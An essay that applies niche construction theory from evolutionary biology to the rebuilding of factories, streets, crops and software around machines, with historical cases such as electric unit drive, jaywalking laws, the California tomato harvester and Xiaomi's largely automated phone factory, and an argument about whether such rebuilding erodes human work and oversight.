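# Niche construction for machines: rebuilding infrastructure to suit AI rather than people

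## What niche construction means, and how it applies to machines

In evolutionary biology, niche construction means organisms changing their surroundings in ways that alter which traits natural selection favours. Nests, burrows, termite mounds and farmland are familiar examples. The idea now also applies to machines, because people are redesigning factories, warehouses, roads, websites, software, markets and laws so that robots and AI systems can work in them more easily. Organisms usually benefit from what they build, but here people change the surroundings to suit machines. This raises the question of whether the changes leave people worse placed, either as workers or as overseers of the machines.

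The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term in the 1980s. Richard Lewontin of Harvard had by then attacked the habit of treating the environment as something "out there" that exists before the organism and sets it problems. Lewontin compressed his objection into equations, which *What’s new about niche construction theory?*, a page by the theory's advocates, reproduces. The standard picture is

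dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E),

where O stands for the organism and E for its environment. Organisms change in a way that depends on themselves and on the environment, while the environment goes its own way. Lewontin left the equation for organisms alone and put O into the equation for the environment:

dE/dt = g(O, E).

Organism and environment now each change the other. The equations are a teaching device. Lewontin's complaint was that biologists studied evolution as if they could leave ecology out, not that they had failed to notice organisms altering their environments.

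### The beaver's dam

A beaver that dams a stream makes a lake. The dam changes the stream's flow, how nutrients cycle, how dead matter decomposes and what grows along the banks. Natural selection then favours traits that help beavers live by a lake. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) gives social behaviour and vulnerability to disease as examples of traits, other than dam building, on which the dam alters selection. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, which can be far longer than any one beaver lives, so young beavers inherit a lake from their parents as well as genes. Odling-Smee calls this legacy of altered surroundings ecological inheritance.

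Laland and colleagues also give three tests that researchers can apply. The first two are enough to establish niche construction. An organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must alter selection on some recipient. The third test, for whether evolution followed, is that at least one recipient population has changed in response. For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown this. The recipient need not be the builder or even belong to the builder's species. For example, a nest also favours other animals that can move into it or lay their eggs there.

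### Is it a cause in its own right?

Biologists agree that beavers change streams but disagree about what kind of evolutionary cause this is. Richard Dawkins treated the dam as an "extended phenotype", an adaptation outside the animal's body. On his account, genes for dam building spread because dams help the beavers that carry those genes, and the dam evolves in the same way as teeth or fur. Laland and Sterelny (2006) quote the biologist George Williams's blunt statement of the traditional view: "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa." Advocates of niche construction reply that Dawkins's account considers only the dam's feedback on the genes for building it. The dam also alters selection on the beaver's other traits and on other species, and continues to do so after the builder has died.

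*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out the disagreement between Kevin Laland, a leading advocate, and the four sceptics who wrote it with him. The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies and recognise four processes that produce it: selection, drift, mutation and migration. They think niche construction can trigger selection, as a change in climate can, but is not a fifth process. They also see no reason why it should generally favour the builder, since parasites competing inside a host sometimes extract so much that they kill the host sooner. Laland replies that creatures that altered their surroundings at random would not stay alive, so the short-term effect on the builder must be positive on average.

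Both sides use dairy farming as a test case. Cattle herding spread before the genes that let adults digest milk, and there is no gene for keeping cows, so the practice is hard to describe as an extended phenotype. Yet it changed which genes selection favoured. The sceptics among Scott-Phillips and colleagues accept that history but say standard theory explains it, because farming changed the diet and natural selection then spread the genes for digesting milk.

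Most of this dispute doesn't affect the comparison with machines, which depends only on dairying having altered who thrived, and both camps agree that it did. But two of the sceptics' points also apply to machines. First, the official definition includes every effect an organism has on the world, even the layer of warm air around a mammal. If every alteration counts, "people construct niches for machines" is true but uninformative. A useful version of the claim has to show that an alteration shifts who does well. Second, Dawkins wanted to reserve the name for organisms that engineer their own surroundings, and thought it pernicious to extend it to by-products. For example, lane markings that people painted for human drivers may also help a camera, but that doesn't mean the road was rebuilt for machines.

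### Building for oneself, and building for something else

Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, claimed that people build their world largely to suit themselves. They were arguing against evolutionary psychologists who held that modern people have stone-age minds, which evolution never prepared for cities. They replied that cities are less foreign than they look because people made them to fit human bodies and needs. A cup, for example, is handy for an animal with a dexterous limb that easily reaches its mouth, but nearly useless for most others. Clothes, refrigerators and air conditioning keep temperature and food supply within the range that human bodies can handle. When the built world did harm, as when crowded towns spread measles and typhoid, people often changed it, for instance by putting in drains.

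Laland and Brown's main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly after people left the conditions in which the species had evolved. This is decent evidence against a large mismatch between people and their surroundings, but it is an average over the whole species and doesn't show who gains from any particular piece of building. Laland and Brown expect immediate benefits for the builders and their customers, but they grant that some other species have suffered badly and that people may eventually suffer too.

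A warehouse laid out for robots still fits the claim that people build for their own benefit, because the owner hopes to profit and the customers hope for cheaper goods. But the layout suits a robot's body and sensors rather than a person's. For example, a robot's sensor can read a coded marker on the floor that means nothing to a person walking over it.

Once the builder and the beneficiary come apart, Lewontin's pair of equations needs a third. With M for machines and P for people, it becomes

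dM/dt = f(M, E), dP/dt = h(P, E) and dE/dt = g(P, M, E).

Machines change with their surroundings because firms buy, tune and copy the ones that do well there and scrap the rest (whether this amounts to natural selection acting on AI systems is a separate question). People rebuild the environment based on what machines can and cannot do, so the equation for the environment includes both P and M. People have their own equation because they go on living and working in a place after rebuilding it for machines, and their skills, jobs and habits may change in response.

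Laland and Brown describe a roughly similar case in biology, in which a population of Kwa-speaking yam growers in West Africa cut clearings in the forest. The clearings increased the amount of standing water, where mosquitoes bred, and malaria became more common. Selection then favoured the sickle-cell gene among the growers, because a single copy protects against malaria. Other Kwa speakers, who farm differently, do not show the same increase in the gene. The parallel is loose, because the growers did not clear the forest to help mosquitoes, whereas people do rebuild for machines on purpose. Still, the case shows that people can end up adapting to changes they made to their environment that benefit another species.

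Inheritance applies fairly easily to machines. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026), a paper on how one might recognise life and technology, argues that inheritance through an altered environment does not depend on what the agents are made of, because it is the structure of the environment that is passed on. A robot that a firm buys next year, for example, will inherit the markers already on the floor. This argument rests on the concept alone, however, and does not show how long any actual setting will last.

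### Floridi's envelope

The philosopher Luciano Floridi reached a similar idea through robotics. Engineers call the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach its envelope. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, turned the noun into a verb, "to envelop", meaning to adapt surroundings to a machine's limited abilities. He mentions the dishwasher in passing as an example of a robot that comes with its envelope. A robot standing at an ordinary sink would have to find each plate, judge how dirty it was and grip it without breaking it. A dishwasher avoids these tasks because racks hold the plates in place, a closed cabinet keeps the water in, and the spray arms only have to turn. People load the racks and learn to buy plates that survive the heat.

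Enveloping used to be confined to the machine's cabinet or the factory. By 2011 Floridi saw it everywhere, and he used it to explain the progress of drones and driverless vehicles. He argued that they were getting around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because of any breakthrough in machine intelligence. He called the trend robust and cumulative. He also warned that technologies might shape the world and then force people to adapt to them, because nothing else would work as well, or in some cases at all. Dishwasher-safe plates are a trivial example. But he thought people who notice this can reject the worst distortions, or tolerate some of them while they wait for a better design.

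Floridi's account depends heavily on the assumption that machines are stupid. He called the branch of AI that seeks to produce real intelligence a "dismal disappointment", and described enveloping as what had been going on in the meantime. Language models have weakened that assumption, since they can read much of what people write for one another. Owners have less reason to rebuild for a machine that can cope with the world as it is. But rebuilding may also bring larger gains when the machine is more capable, because it can do more work once the obstacles are gone. Which effect is larger probably varies by setting, and it can't be determined by reasoning about envelopes.

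### AI systems as the builders

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) use the term differently in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, calling AI systems themselves niche constructors. They mean AI agents, which use tools and other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which alters the codebases it works on and so creates new openings for its own later work. They also cite OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users have connected to robots, and a small model-training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, to which AI agents contributed 110 code optimisations in 12 hours.

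This is closer to the beaver than enveloping is, because the system that does the building, or its successor, is the one that benefits. The evidence is thin. The examples show agents altering their surroundings, which is the first of the biologists' three tests. The second test requires evidence that an altered codebase favours later agents over other agents or over human programmers, and the examples do not measure this. Baciak and colleagues say that niche construction by agents has not caused a phase transition in AI, which they define as a sudden jump in the rate at which deployment shifts between different systems.

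Both usages can apply to the same piece of software, if programmers reorganise it to suit an agent and the agent then reorganises it further. It still helps to distinguish them, because a company or legislature that rebuilds something has decided to do so and could have declined, whereas an agent may rebuild it as a side effect of other work without anyone having decided on it. The argument below concerns rebuilding by people.

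### An argument in five steps

These ideas suggest an argument that rebuilding for machines will put the people who do it at a disadvantage. The first four steps describe a self-reinforcing process. The fifth concerns control and links the argument to the broader hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence as the economy and the state come to depend on them less. Any of the five steps could be false even if others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

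1. Rebuilding pays. An owner who adapts a place to machines gets back more than the work costs. Owners who rebuilt and lost money, or who later restored the old arrangement, would count against this. So would machines that improved quickly enough to work in unaltered surroundings, since the owner would then have paid for alterations that nobody needed.

2. Rebuilding raises machine performance relative to human performance. Let m be what a machine produces for a given cost and h what a person produces for the same cost. The claim is that m/h goes up. It isn't enough for m to rise, because clear labels and tidy documentation help people too, and measurements in which people gained as much as machines would refute the step for that setting. Nor does a rise in m/h mean that the machine wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine goes from 40 units to 80 while the person stays at 100.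 The ratio has doubled and the person is still the better choice.

3. Rivals must copy it. Competitors who keep the old arrangement lose business until they rebuild or close. Firms that declined to rebuild and held their share of the market for years would be evidence against this, perhaps because they serve customers whom machines serve badly. Shared settings such as roads need a different test. One decision changes a road for everyone, so the question there is whether people who object can block the change or avoid its effects.

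4. The rebuilt setting persists, and newcomers inherit it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) counts lock-in to technological standards among the niches that human cultures build for themselves, and a standard can certainly bind firms that had no part in choosing it. But a beaver's dam lasts only while beavers keep it up. Settings that went back to their old form cheaply once an owner stopped paying, or that newcomers found easy to bypass, would count against this step.

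5. Oversight becomes harder. Human oversight means people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. In an abstract for a talk, *Enveloping the World*, Floridi pointed to financial markets and online commerce as places where the only relevant data may be machine-readable and where software acts within fractions of a second. A rebuilt setting in which inspectors caught more errors than before, or stopped a faulty machine sooner, would be evidence against the step. Such a result is quite possible, because the structured records that software needs can also give an auditor a much fuller trail than paper did. The records are of less help where speed is the problem. An auditor can use them to explain a bad decision afterwards, but by then the software has already acted on it.

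## Earlier rebuilding for machines: factories, streets and tomatoes

People rebuilt workplaces and public spaces to suit machines long before AI. Three American cases are old enough to show the results: the electric factory, the city street remade for cars, and the tomato that California growers planted because a machine could pick it. The rebuilding spread at very different speeds, and different people lost out in each case.

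### The electric factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes metal line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the engine's motion to the line shafts, then to shorter shafts beside them, and finally to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Factories were also tall, with many floors stacked around the central engine (History News Network).

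Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else unchanged. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, for example, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This could be worth doing if it brought in cheap power from a distant river, but it did little to improve the factory itself. Turning the shafting used between a third and three quarters of a steam engine's power, and the new motor had to turn the same shafting. Fuel was also only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so cutting fuel use by a quarter would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

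In the 1890s some firms tried an intermediate arrangement, in which each motor drove a small group of machines through a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. Firms with this arrangement typically used 20 to 25% less coal, and they could shut down one department while another worked late.

The larger change was to give every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more. But managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, which reduced carrying. With no shafts overhead, cranes could lift heavy pieces anywhere in the building, and the roof no longer had to hold up tons of metal. Owners also had less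 reason to stack floors around an engine. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Hal Varian on the "lighter, and more modular, single story factories" that followed, in which a product could move from one step to the next on the same floor.

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. He said output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Enthusiasts were swapping these figures at engineering meetings, so the figures probably overrepresent the successes. Still, even half that gain would have been worth far more than anything a factory could save on coal.

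The change took decades. According to Devine, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These percentages overstate how far factories had been redesigned, because they include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors that each drove a single machine. Unit drive became the most common method only in the 1920s.

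The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer", a paper for economists thinking about information technology. In 1900, Edison's light bulb and first power stations were as old as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when David was writing (David, 1990). It took another two decades for electric motors to drive half of factory machinery. David attributed the delay largely to old factories that still worked, since replacing them often wasn't profitable. Devine adds that toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built to run off belts and pulleys, and that many firms had to wait until electric utilities could sell them cheap power.

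Once the redesign spread, output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew faster, rising by 3.1% a year after 1919 compared with 1.3% a year before. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to the new kind of factory. The timing is consistent with this, although national averages can't separate the effect of factory layouts from that of everything else that changed after the First World War.

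Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64% while total hours worked fell by about 5%, according to figures Devine reproduces. Owners gained, but the totals don't show which workers lost their jobs or whether those who stayed earned more. Removing the belts made the work more pleasant in some respects, because they had blocked the light and spread greasy dust. Small manufacturers also gained. Many had been renting shaft power along with floor space in someone else's building, and could now buy electricity from a utility.

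Some owners kept the old arrangement and stayed in business. One shoe factory in Maine ran on line shafts until 1962. One case doesn't show how many others closed, but it suggests that the pressure to copy a rival's redesign can be weak for a long time.

The steam factory fits what Floridi calls enveloping better than the electric factory does. Owners had arranged the building and the work around the limitations of a steam engine and its shafts. Electric motors had fewer limitations, and the redesign let managers arrange the factory around the work.

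### The city street

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) shows that in 1910 most Americans thought a city street was for anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct other people. Pedestrians, pushcart sellers and children at play shared it with streetcars and horses. Judges tended to agree, and one in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists."

A car was of limited use in such a street. People bought cars because they were faster than horses, but in 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour. The police could hardly enforce limits that low. Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

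Many people wanted to alter the car and leave the street as it was. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have governors, speed-limiting devices that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Norton argues that the scare taught the industry it had to change people's minds about what a street was for.

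Motoring groups and safety campaigners used the word "jaywalker" to discourage people from crossing the road away from the corner. A jay was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" originally meant someone who didn't know how to walk in a city and got in the way of other pedestrians. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling offenders that they were jaywalking. In a New York safety parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a Model T repeatedly bumped into him from behind.

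The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, collected the results and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Before any completed forms had come back, George Graham, who ran the effort, announced that pedestrians would turn out to be at fault in most cases. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles using "jaywalker" or a related word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

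Getting people to take jaywalking seriously as an offence was harder. Kansas City was the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts on the historian's work. But a safety expert from the city later described women hitting policemen with parasols for trying to keep pedestrians off the roadway, and the police relaxed enforcement.

Los Angeles found a method that worked better. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which came into force in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals, or face a fine. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it ran a publicity campaign, with nightly talks on every radio station in the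 week before the rules took effect. The police then mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. A year later a reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals, and other cities copied the ordinance.

Norton concludes that by 1930 most people agreed that a pedestrian who held up traffic was a jaywalker. This change in opinion had taken about 20 years and came before most of the physical rebuilding. In his account, engineers could build urban highways only after people had accepted that streets were mainly for cars.

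Scott Bottles, a historian whose study of Los Angeles Norton cites, gave the industry less credit and thought the public simply preferred driving to mass transport. The Cincinnati vote fits that view, although the industry's spending makes the result hard to interpret. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the Los Angeles publicity campaign, admitted that pedestrian control was not particularly hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Norton's evidence shows clearly what the industry wanted and did, but less clearly how many minds it changed, since more people were buying cars anyway and fast traffic was already frightening others off the road. For example, hardly anyone in Los Angeles used the new right to stop cars by raising a hand, because pedestrians didn't believe the drivers would stop.

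Motorists and manufacturers gained from all this. Pedestrians lost the free use of the roadway and children lost a place to play, although Los Angeles voters approved money for tunnels that let children walk to school under the traffic. A shoemaker in Maine could keep his line shafts, but streets were shared, so anyone who objected to changing them had to win the political argument for the whole city, as the Cincinnati petitioners tried and failed to do.

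### The California tomato

Researchers bred canning tomatoes to suit harvesting machines. Hand pickers went through a field three or four times, taking only the ripe fruit each time. A machine goes through once, cutting the plants from the ground and shaking the tomatoes loose, so it needs tomatoes that ripen at about the same time and don't split when shaken.

Researchers at the University of California worked on both the harvesting machine and the tomato. According to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016), the engineer Colby Lorenzen and the plant breeder Jack Hanna began developing a harvester in 1949, and by 1960 the university had patented a new tomato variety. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, calls the varieties bred for the machine hardier, sturdier and less tasty.

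California's tomato growers switched to mechanical harvesters quickly. According to *Contradictory Impacts*, The Henry Ford museum's account of the harvester, 25 machines picked about 0.5% of the state's crop in 1961. Between 1965 and 1966, the number of machines rose from 250 to 512 and their share of the crop from 20% to 70%. By 1970 their share was 99.9%. Vegetable Growers News gives 25% for 1965 and 95% for 1970, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both accounts the switch took only a few years.

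This was much faster than in the factories, probably in part because growers replant tomatoes every year, so a new variety didn't require anyone to write off an old building. Labour also became scarce. In 1964 the US government ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms, and demand for harvesters jumped.

As California switched to machine harvesting, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, Winner reports, yet the state produced substantially more tomatoes. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited large growers. Winner also cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

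Some of those jobs might have gone anyway. The end of the Bracero programme had already cut off a supply of pickers, and the Food & Environment Reporting Network mentions one account that the harvester kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. If that is right, comparing the number of jobs before and after exaggerates the machine's effect on pickers. The growers who left would still not have benefited, because other people grew the tomatoes that stayed in the state.

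*Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) compared the benefits of the tomato harvester with what public and private bodies had spent developing it, and estimated the gross return to society at around 1,000%. It found that the return would still have been highly favourable if those who gained from the harvester had fully compensated displaced workers for their lost wages. They paid no compensation, and the pickers, who had no union, didn't demand any.

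This seems like good evidence that the harvester made California richer overall. It is much weaker evidence that the change was acceptable, because hypothetical compensation doesn't help the people who lost their jobs. That compensation also covered only lost wages, not the losses of growers who gave up. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies to share the benefits and costs more equally.

### Winner's argument

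The political theorist Langdon Winner used the tomato harvester to argue that machines can have political qualities. The usual reply is that only people have politics, and that what matters is the social or economic system in which a machine operates. Winner partly agreed, but objected that, taken literally, this reply implies that a machine's design makes no difference.

In some of his examples, someone clearly meant to do harm. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory at a cost of about $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who had organised the union, so rebuilding the factory benefited him even though it didn't improve production.

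Winner argues that publicly funded agricultural research had favoured large farms for decades, so an expensive machine suited to large farms counted as an obvious success. Farmworkers' lawyers made a similar complaint when they sued the university, but the lawsuit eventually failed. Winner accepts that nobody plotted against the small tomato growers, and cites two people who studied the controversy and concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry.

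The same harvester might have had different effects if small growers had shared or hired machines, so its price alone doesn't prove that most of them had to leave. Winner says the machines were compatible only with highly concentrated growing, but he doesn't examine the alternatives. His more general point, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices. He also distinguishes the decision to adopt a machine from later decisions about its features. Electronic sorters, which manufacturers added to the harvester after its basic design had settled, changed its effects on wealth and power again.

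### What the three cases have in common

In each case most of the gain came after people had redesigned something other than the machine. Motors did little for a factory until managers moved the other equipment, and the harvester needed a tomato it wouldn't crush. Cars fit this pattern less well because they were already useful on country roads, but in a city their speed was of little use while pedestrians could walk where they liked.

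The redesigns also outlasted the first machines. Manufacturers switched from direct-current to alternating-current motors without bringing back line shafts, growers kept planting firm tomatoes for harvesters with electronic sorters, and American cities still have rules against jaywalking. But line shafts had also outlasted the steam engine, and some older plants, including the Maine shoe factory, kept turning them with electric motors until the 1960s. A setting can persist because replacing it costs money, whether or not it still suits the machines in use.

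Finally, people still operated the machines. Workers ran the lathes and drove the cars, and crews rode the early harvesters to sort the fruit by hand. Those who lost out were mostly people without the machine, such as pedestrians, hand pickers and growers who couldn't afford a harvester. Some of them could start using one, for instance by buying a car, but harvester crews employed only some of the pickers they replaced.

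The three cases are therefore a poor test of whether rebuilding raises a machine's performance relative to a person's. A motor-driven lathe and its operator produced their output together, so a better layout raised the performance of both.

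## Factories that run without people on the floor

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is one that can run with nobody on the production floor. The name comes from the idea that robots don't need light. Unlike the electric factories of the 1920s, a lights-out factory has no workers at the machines, so its designers can fit the product, the production line and the building to what robots can do.

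A few companies have run factories without people on the floor for decades. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, opened its first fully automated line in 2001. By 2003 it had a factory near Mount Fuji where robots built about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to a month, according to New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*. Fanuc turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

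### Making a production line fit for robots

Preparing a factory to run without people starts with the design of the product. In *Design for Robotic Assembly* (Sprovieri, 2023), Thierry Dumont of Bosch Rexroth, which builds factory automation, says it is harder to build a robotic station for a product that people used to assemble by hand than for one designed for machines from the start. If his engineers are involved early, they can add features whose only purpose is to make the product easier to assemble.

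Unlike a person, most robots can't hold a part and a tool at once, and the simpler kinds, which move along only three or four axes, may be unable to turn a product over to reach the underside. Designers therefore try to make a product that a robot can build in layers from the bottom up, adding every part from above. Turning the product over takes time, makes the fixtures that hold it more expensive, and may require a costlier six-axis robot.

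Each part also needs somewhere for the robot to grip it. Two parallel surfaces suit a two-fingered gripper, and a small added lip can make the hold more reliable. It helps if one gripper fits every part a robot handles, because the robot can't assemble anything while it changes grippers. Flexible parts need special grippers and fixtures and are harder to feed into the line. Designers also add chamfers, sloped edges that guide a part into its hole when the robot is slightly off target. Snap fits then hold the part in place without screws, welding or glue.

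The next step is to make each part easy for the robot to find. Trays can hold parts in pockets, always the same way up and with room for the gripper's fingers. Vibrating feeders can line parts up in a track if the parts are shaped so that they don't tangle. Parts can also ride loose on a conveyor while a camera locates them for the robot. The camera avoids the need for special feeders, but some redesign remains, because the parts must look the same every time and designers may have to add a bump to one side so that the camera can tell it from the other.

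All this has to work almost perfectly. Tom Reek of Schunk, which makes grippers, told Sprovieri that "even one miss in 100 opportunities is a fail."

Every extra version of a product makes automation more work. One of Reek's customers wanted a robot to pick up glass bottles by the neck, but each kind of bottle had a different neck. The line moved too fast for the robot to change grippers, so the engineers cut a profile for each kind of bottle into each finger. They could do this because they knew all the bottles in advance. With enough versions, as in car plants, programming the robots and keeping them up to date can cost more than they save. WardsAuto's *Humans replacing robots in auto manufacturing roles* quotes a carmaker explaining that it was saving money by employing more people because it now built so many variants.

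Workers who handle parts can also notice faulty ones, so a line without workers needs sensors for this. At Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, tens of thousands of sensors track conditions such as soldering temperature, the pressure of robot arms and the vibration of conveyor belts. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) gives the example of glue, which becomes thicker or thinner with the weather. The factory's software recalculates the pump pressure to keep the bond equally strong.

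The building can be the last thing to change. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* explains that walkways, lighting and break schedules shape an ordinary plant, but robot movement and camera requirements matter more in a dark factory. Robots can stand closer together when nobody has to walk between them, and owners can save on heating. Phone factories have another reason to keep people out, because people bring in dust that can ruin tiny components. At Changping, filters clean the air, and the air pressure inside keeps dust from drifting in.

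Fewer parts and chamfered edges make a product easier for people as well as machines to assemble, but removing the walkways only makes sense if people will not return to the factory floor.

### Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping

The Changping factory began operating in February 2024 and cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $340 million. It has 11 production lines and makes Xiaomi's more expensive phones. Xiaomi had already tried the approach at a smaller pilot factory, which made about a million folding phones a year.

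Machines first place microscopic components on circuit boards. Robot arms carry up to 40 boards at a time for testing, and another robot strengthens them with cushioning and steel plates. Robots then take the boards to final assembly, where machines attach the back cover and check the phone's water resistance and appearance. Further tests cover the camera, screen, antenna, sound and power consumption. Duc reports that people load components into the placement machines and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. A long-term testing chamber holds more than 2,400 phones and spares workers from harsh conditions.

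Xiaomi says it developed all the factory's software and 96.8% of its hardware itself. Its engineers can change a component or a production step without negotiating with an outside manufacturer. This makes it easier to design the phone and the production line together, as Dumont recommends.

Much of the publicity made the factory sound more automated than it is. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site. New Atlas also reported that no humans worked on the lines, although a Xiaomi video showed a few staff in gowns and caps in a control room. SlashGear found that people still supervise and maintain the factory, and that Xiaomi claims 81% automation across the production line. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) had said only that robots did most of the work.

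Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, said that "100% of the key processes are automated." Both this figure and the 81% can be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. Neither percentage shows how many people work at Changping. If the 81% counts steps in production, the remaining steps could require most of the labour.

The claim that the factory makes a phone every second is too high. That would come to 31.5 million phones a year, but the factory's stated capacity is about 10 million. SlashGear gives the real rate as one every 3.15 seconds, which is the average if the factory runs at full capacity every second of the year. It may well make fewer. If 11 lines shared the work equally at that rate, each would finish a phone about every 35 seconds.

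Xiaomi has also given a third figure. Chiang (2025) visited in December 2025, when the company first let foreign reporters in. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* reports both a phone every six seconds and a capacity of up to 10 million a year. These don't match, since one phone every six seconds is only 5.3 million a year. Chiang and Duc both present six seconds as the time to produce a whole phone, though it may refer to one stage of production.

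Cynthia Chen, a marketing director at Xiaomi, gave Chiang the 81% figure and said that 99% of the factory's phones passed inspection, compared with an industry standard of 98%. If that is right, the factory produces about half the usual share of faulty phones. But she was speaking on a press tour shortly before a phone launch. Xiaomi's published figures also don't show how the cost of making a phone at Changping compares with the cost at an ordinary factory. Without that, it's hard to know whether the rebuilding has paid for itself or how much it has helped robots compete with human workers.

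Xiaomi shipped 165.2 million smartphones in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Even at full capacity, the Changping factory could have supplied only about 6% of them.

### How many factories run lights-out

No reliable count of lights-out factories seems to exist, and any count would depend on how strictly the term was defined. Changping would qualify only under a loose definition. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests computer chips, claims 56 of them. A Philips factory in the Netherlands used 128 robots to make electric razors but kept nine people at the end of the line to check quality.

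Few factories run with the lights off all the time, and many do so only between shifts. Some machine shops, for example, leave computer-controlled cutting tools running at night and at weekends. Workers load the metal before they leave and take out the finished parts when they return, though shops commonly keep somebody near the machines in case of trouble.

The most automated plants tend to make standardised things, such as chips and batteries. SlashGear considers Xiaomi's factory unusual because phones are fiddly to assemble and the models change often. People remain useful where the work varies. A report carried by WYSU (2019), an American public radio station, described car plants where robots did dangerous, monotonous or very precise jobs, while people did work that depended on touch, switched between tasks and made decisions. People also improved the process, and Volvo had applied for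 several patents based on ideas from workers at a new plant. Xiaomi claims that its software can also find and fix problems and help improve production, but hasn't given figures that would allow a comparison.

### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM) tried to solve its problems with automation four decades before Changping, and gained little for the money. When Roger Smith became chairman in 1981, Japanese carmakers were selling small, reliable cars in America at prices GM struggled to match. Smith blamed the cost of labour and thought robots could "do anything", according to *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study.

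In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes a plan for 4,000 robots, meant to make production more flexible as well as cheaper. Three years later GM opened a plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, with 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles to carry parts. According to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, it cost $500 million, and the builders bulldozed an entire inner-city neighbourhood, Poletown, to make room for it. A trade journalist later recalled in WardsAuto feeling euphoric about the new technology, which was supposed to wipe out a Japanese cost advantage of $2,000 a car.

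At Hamtramck, some robots smashed into the cars or tore each other apart. Others fitted the wrong equipment or sprayed paint everywhere, and the driverless vehicles often broke down. *Results*, another page from the University of Texas, adds that the monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. Some of GM's new plants ran at half capacity because of faults in the computer systems.

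GM reported in 1985 that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. By 1986 it had become the industry's high-cost producer. It made 11.7 cars per employee, while Ford made 16.1 and Toyota as many as 57.7. That comparison overstates GM's disadvantage, because GM made more than two thirds of its own parts, and a company that buys more of its parts needs fewer employees per car. But Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of the University of California, Los Angeles, also found that GM's plants fell further behind Toyota's between 1984 and 1991, when the robots should have been improving GM's performance.

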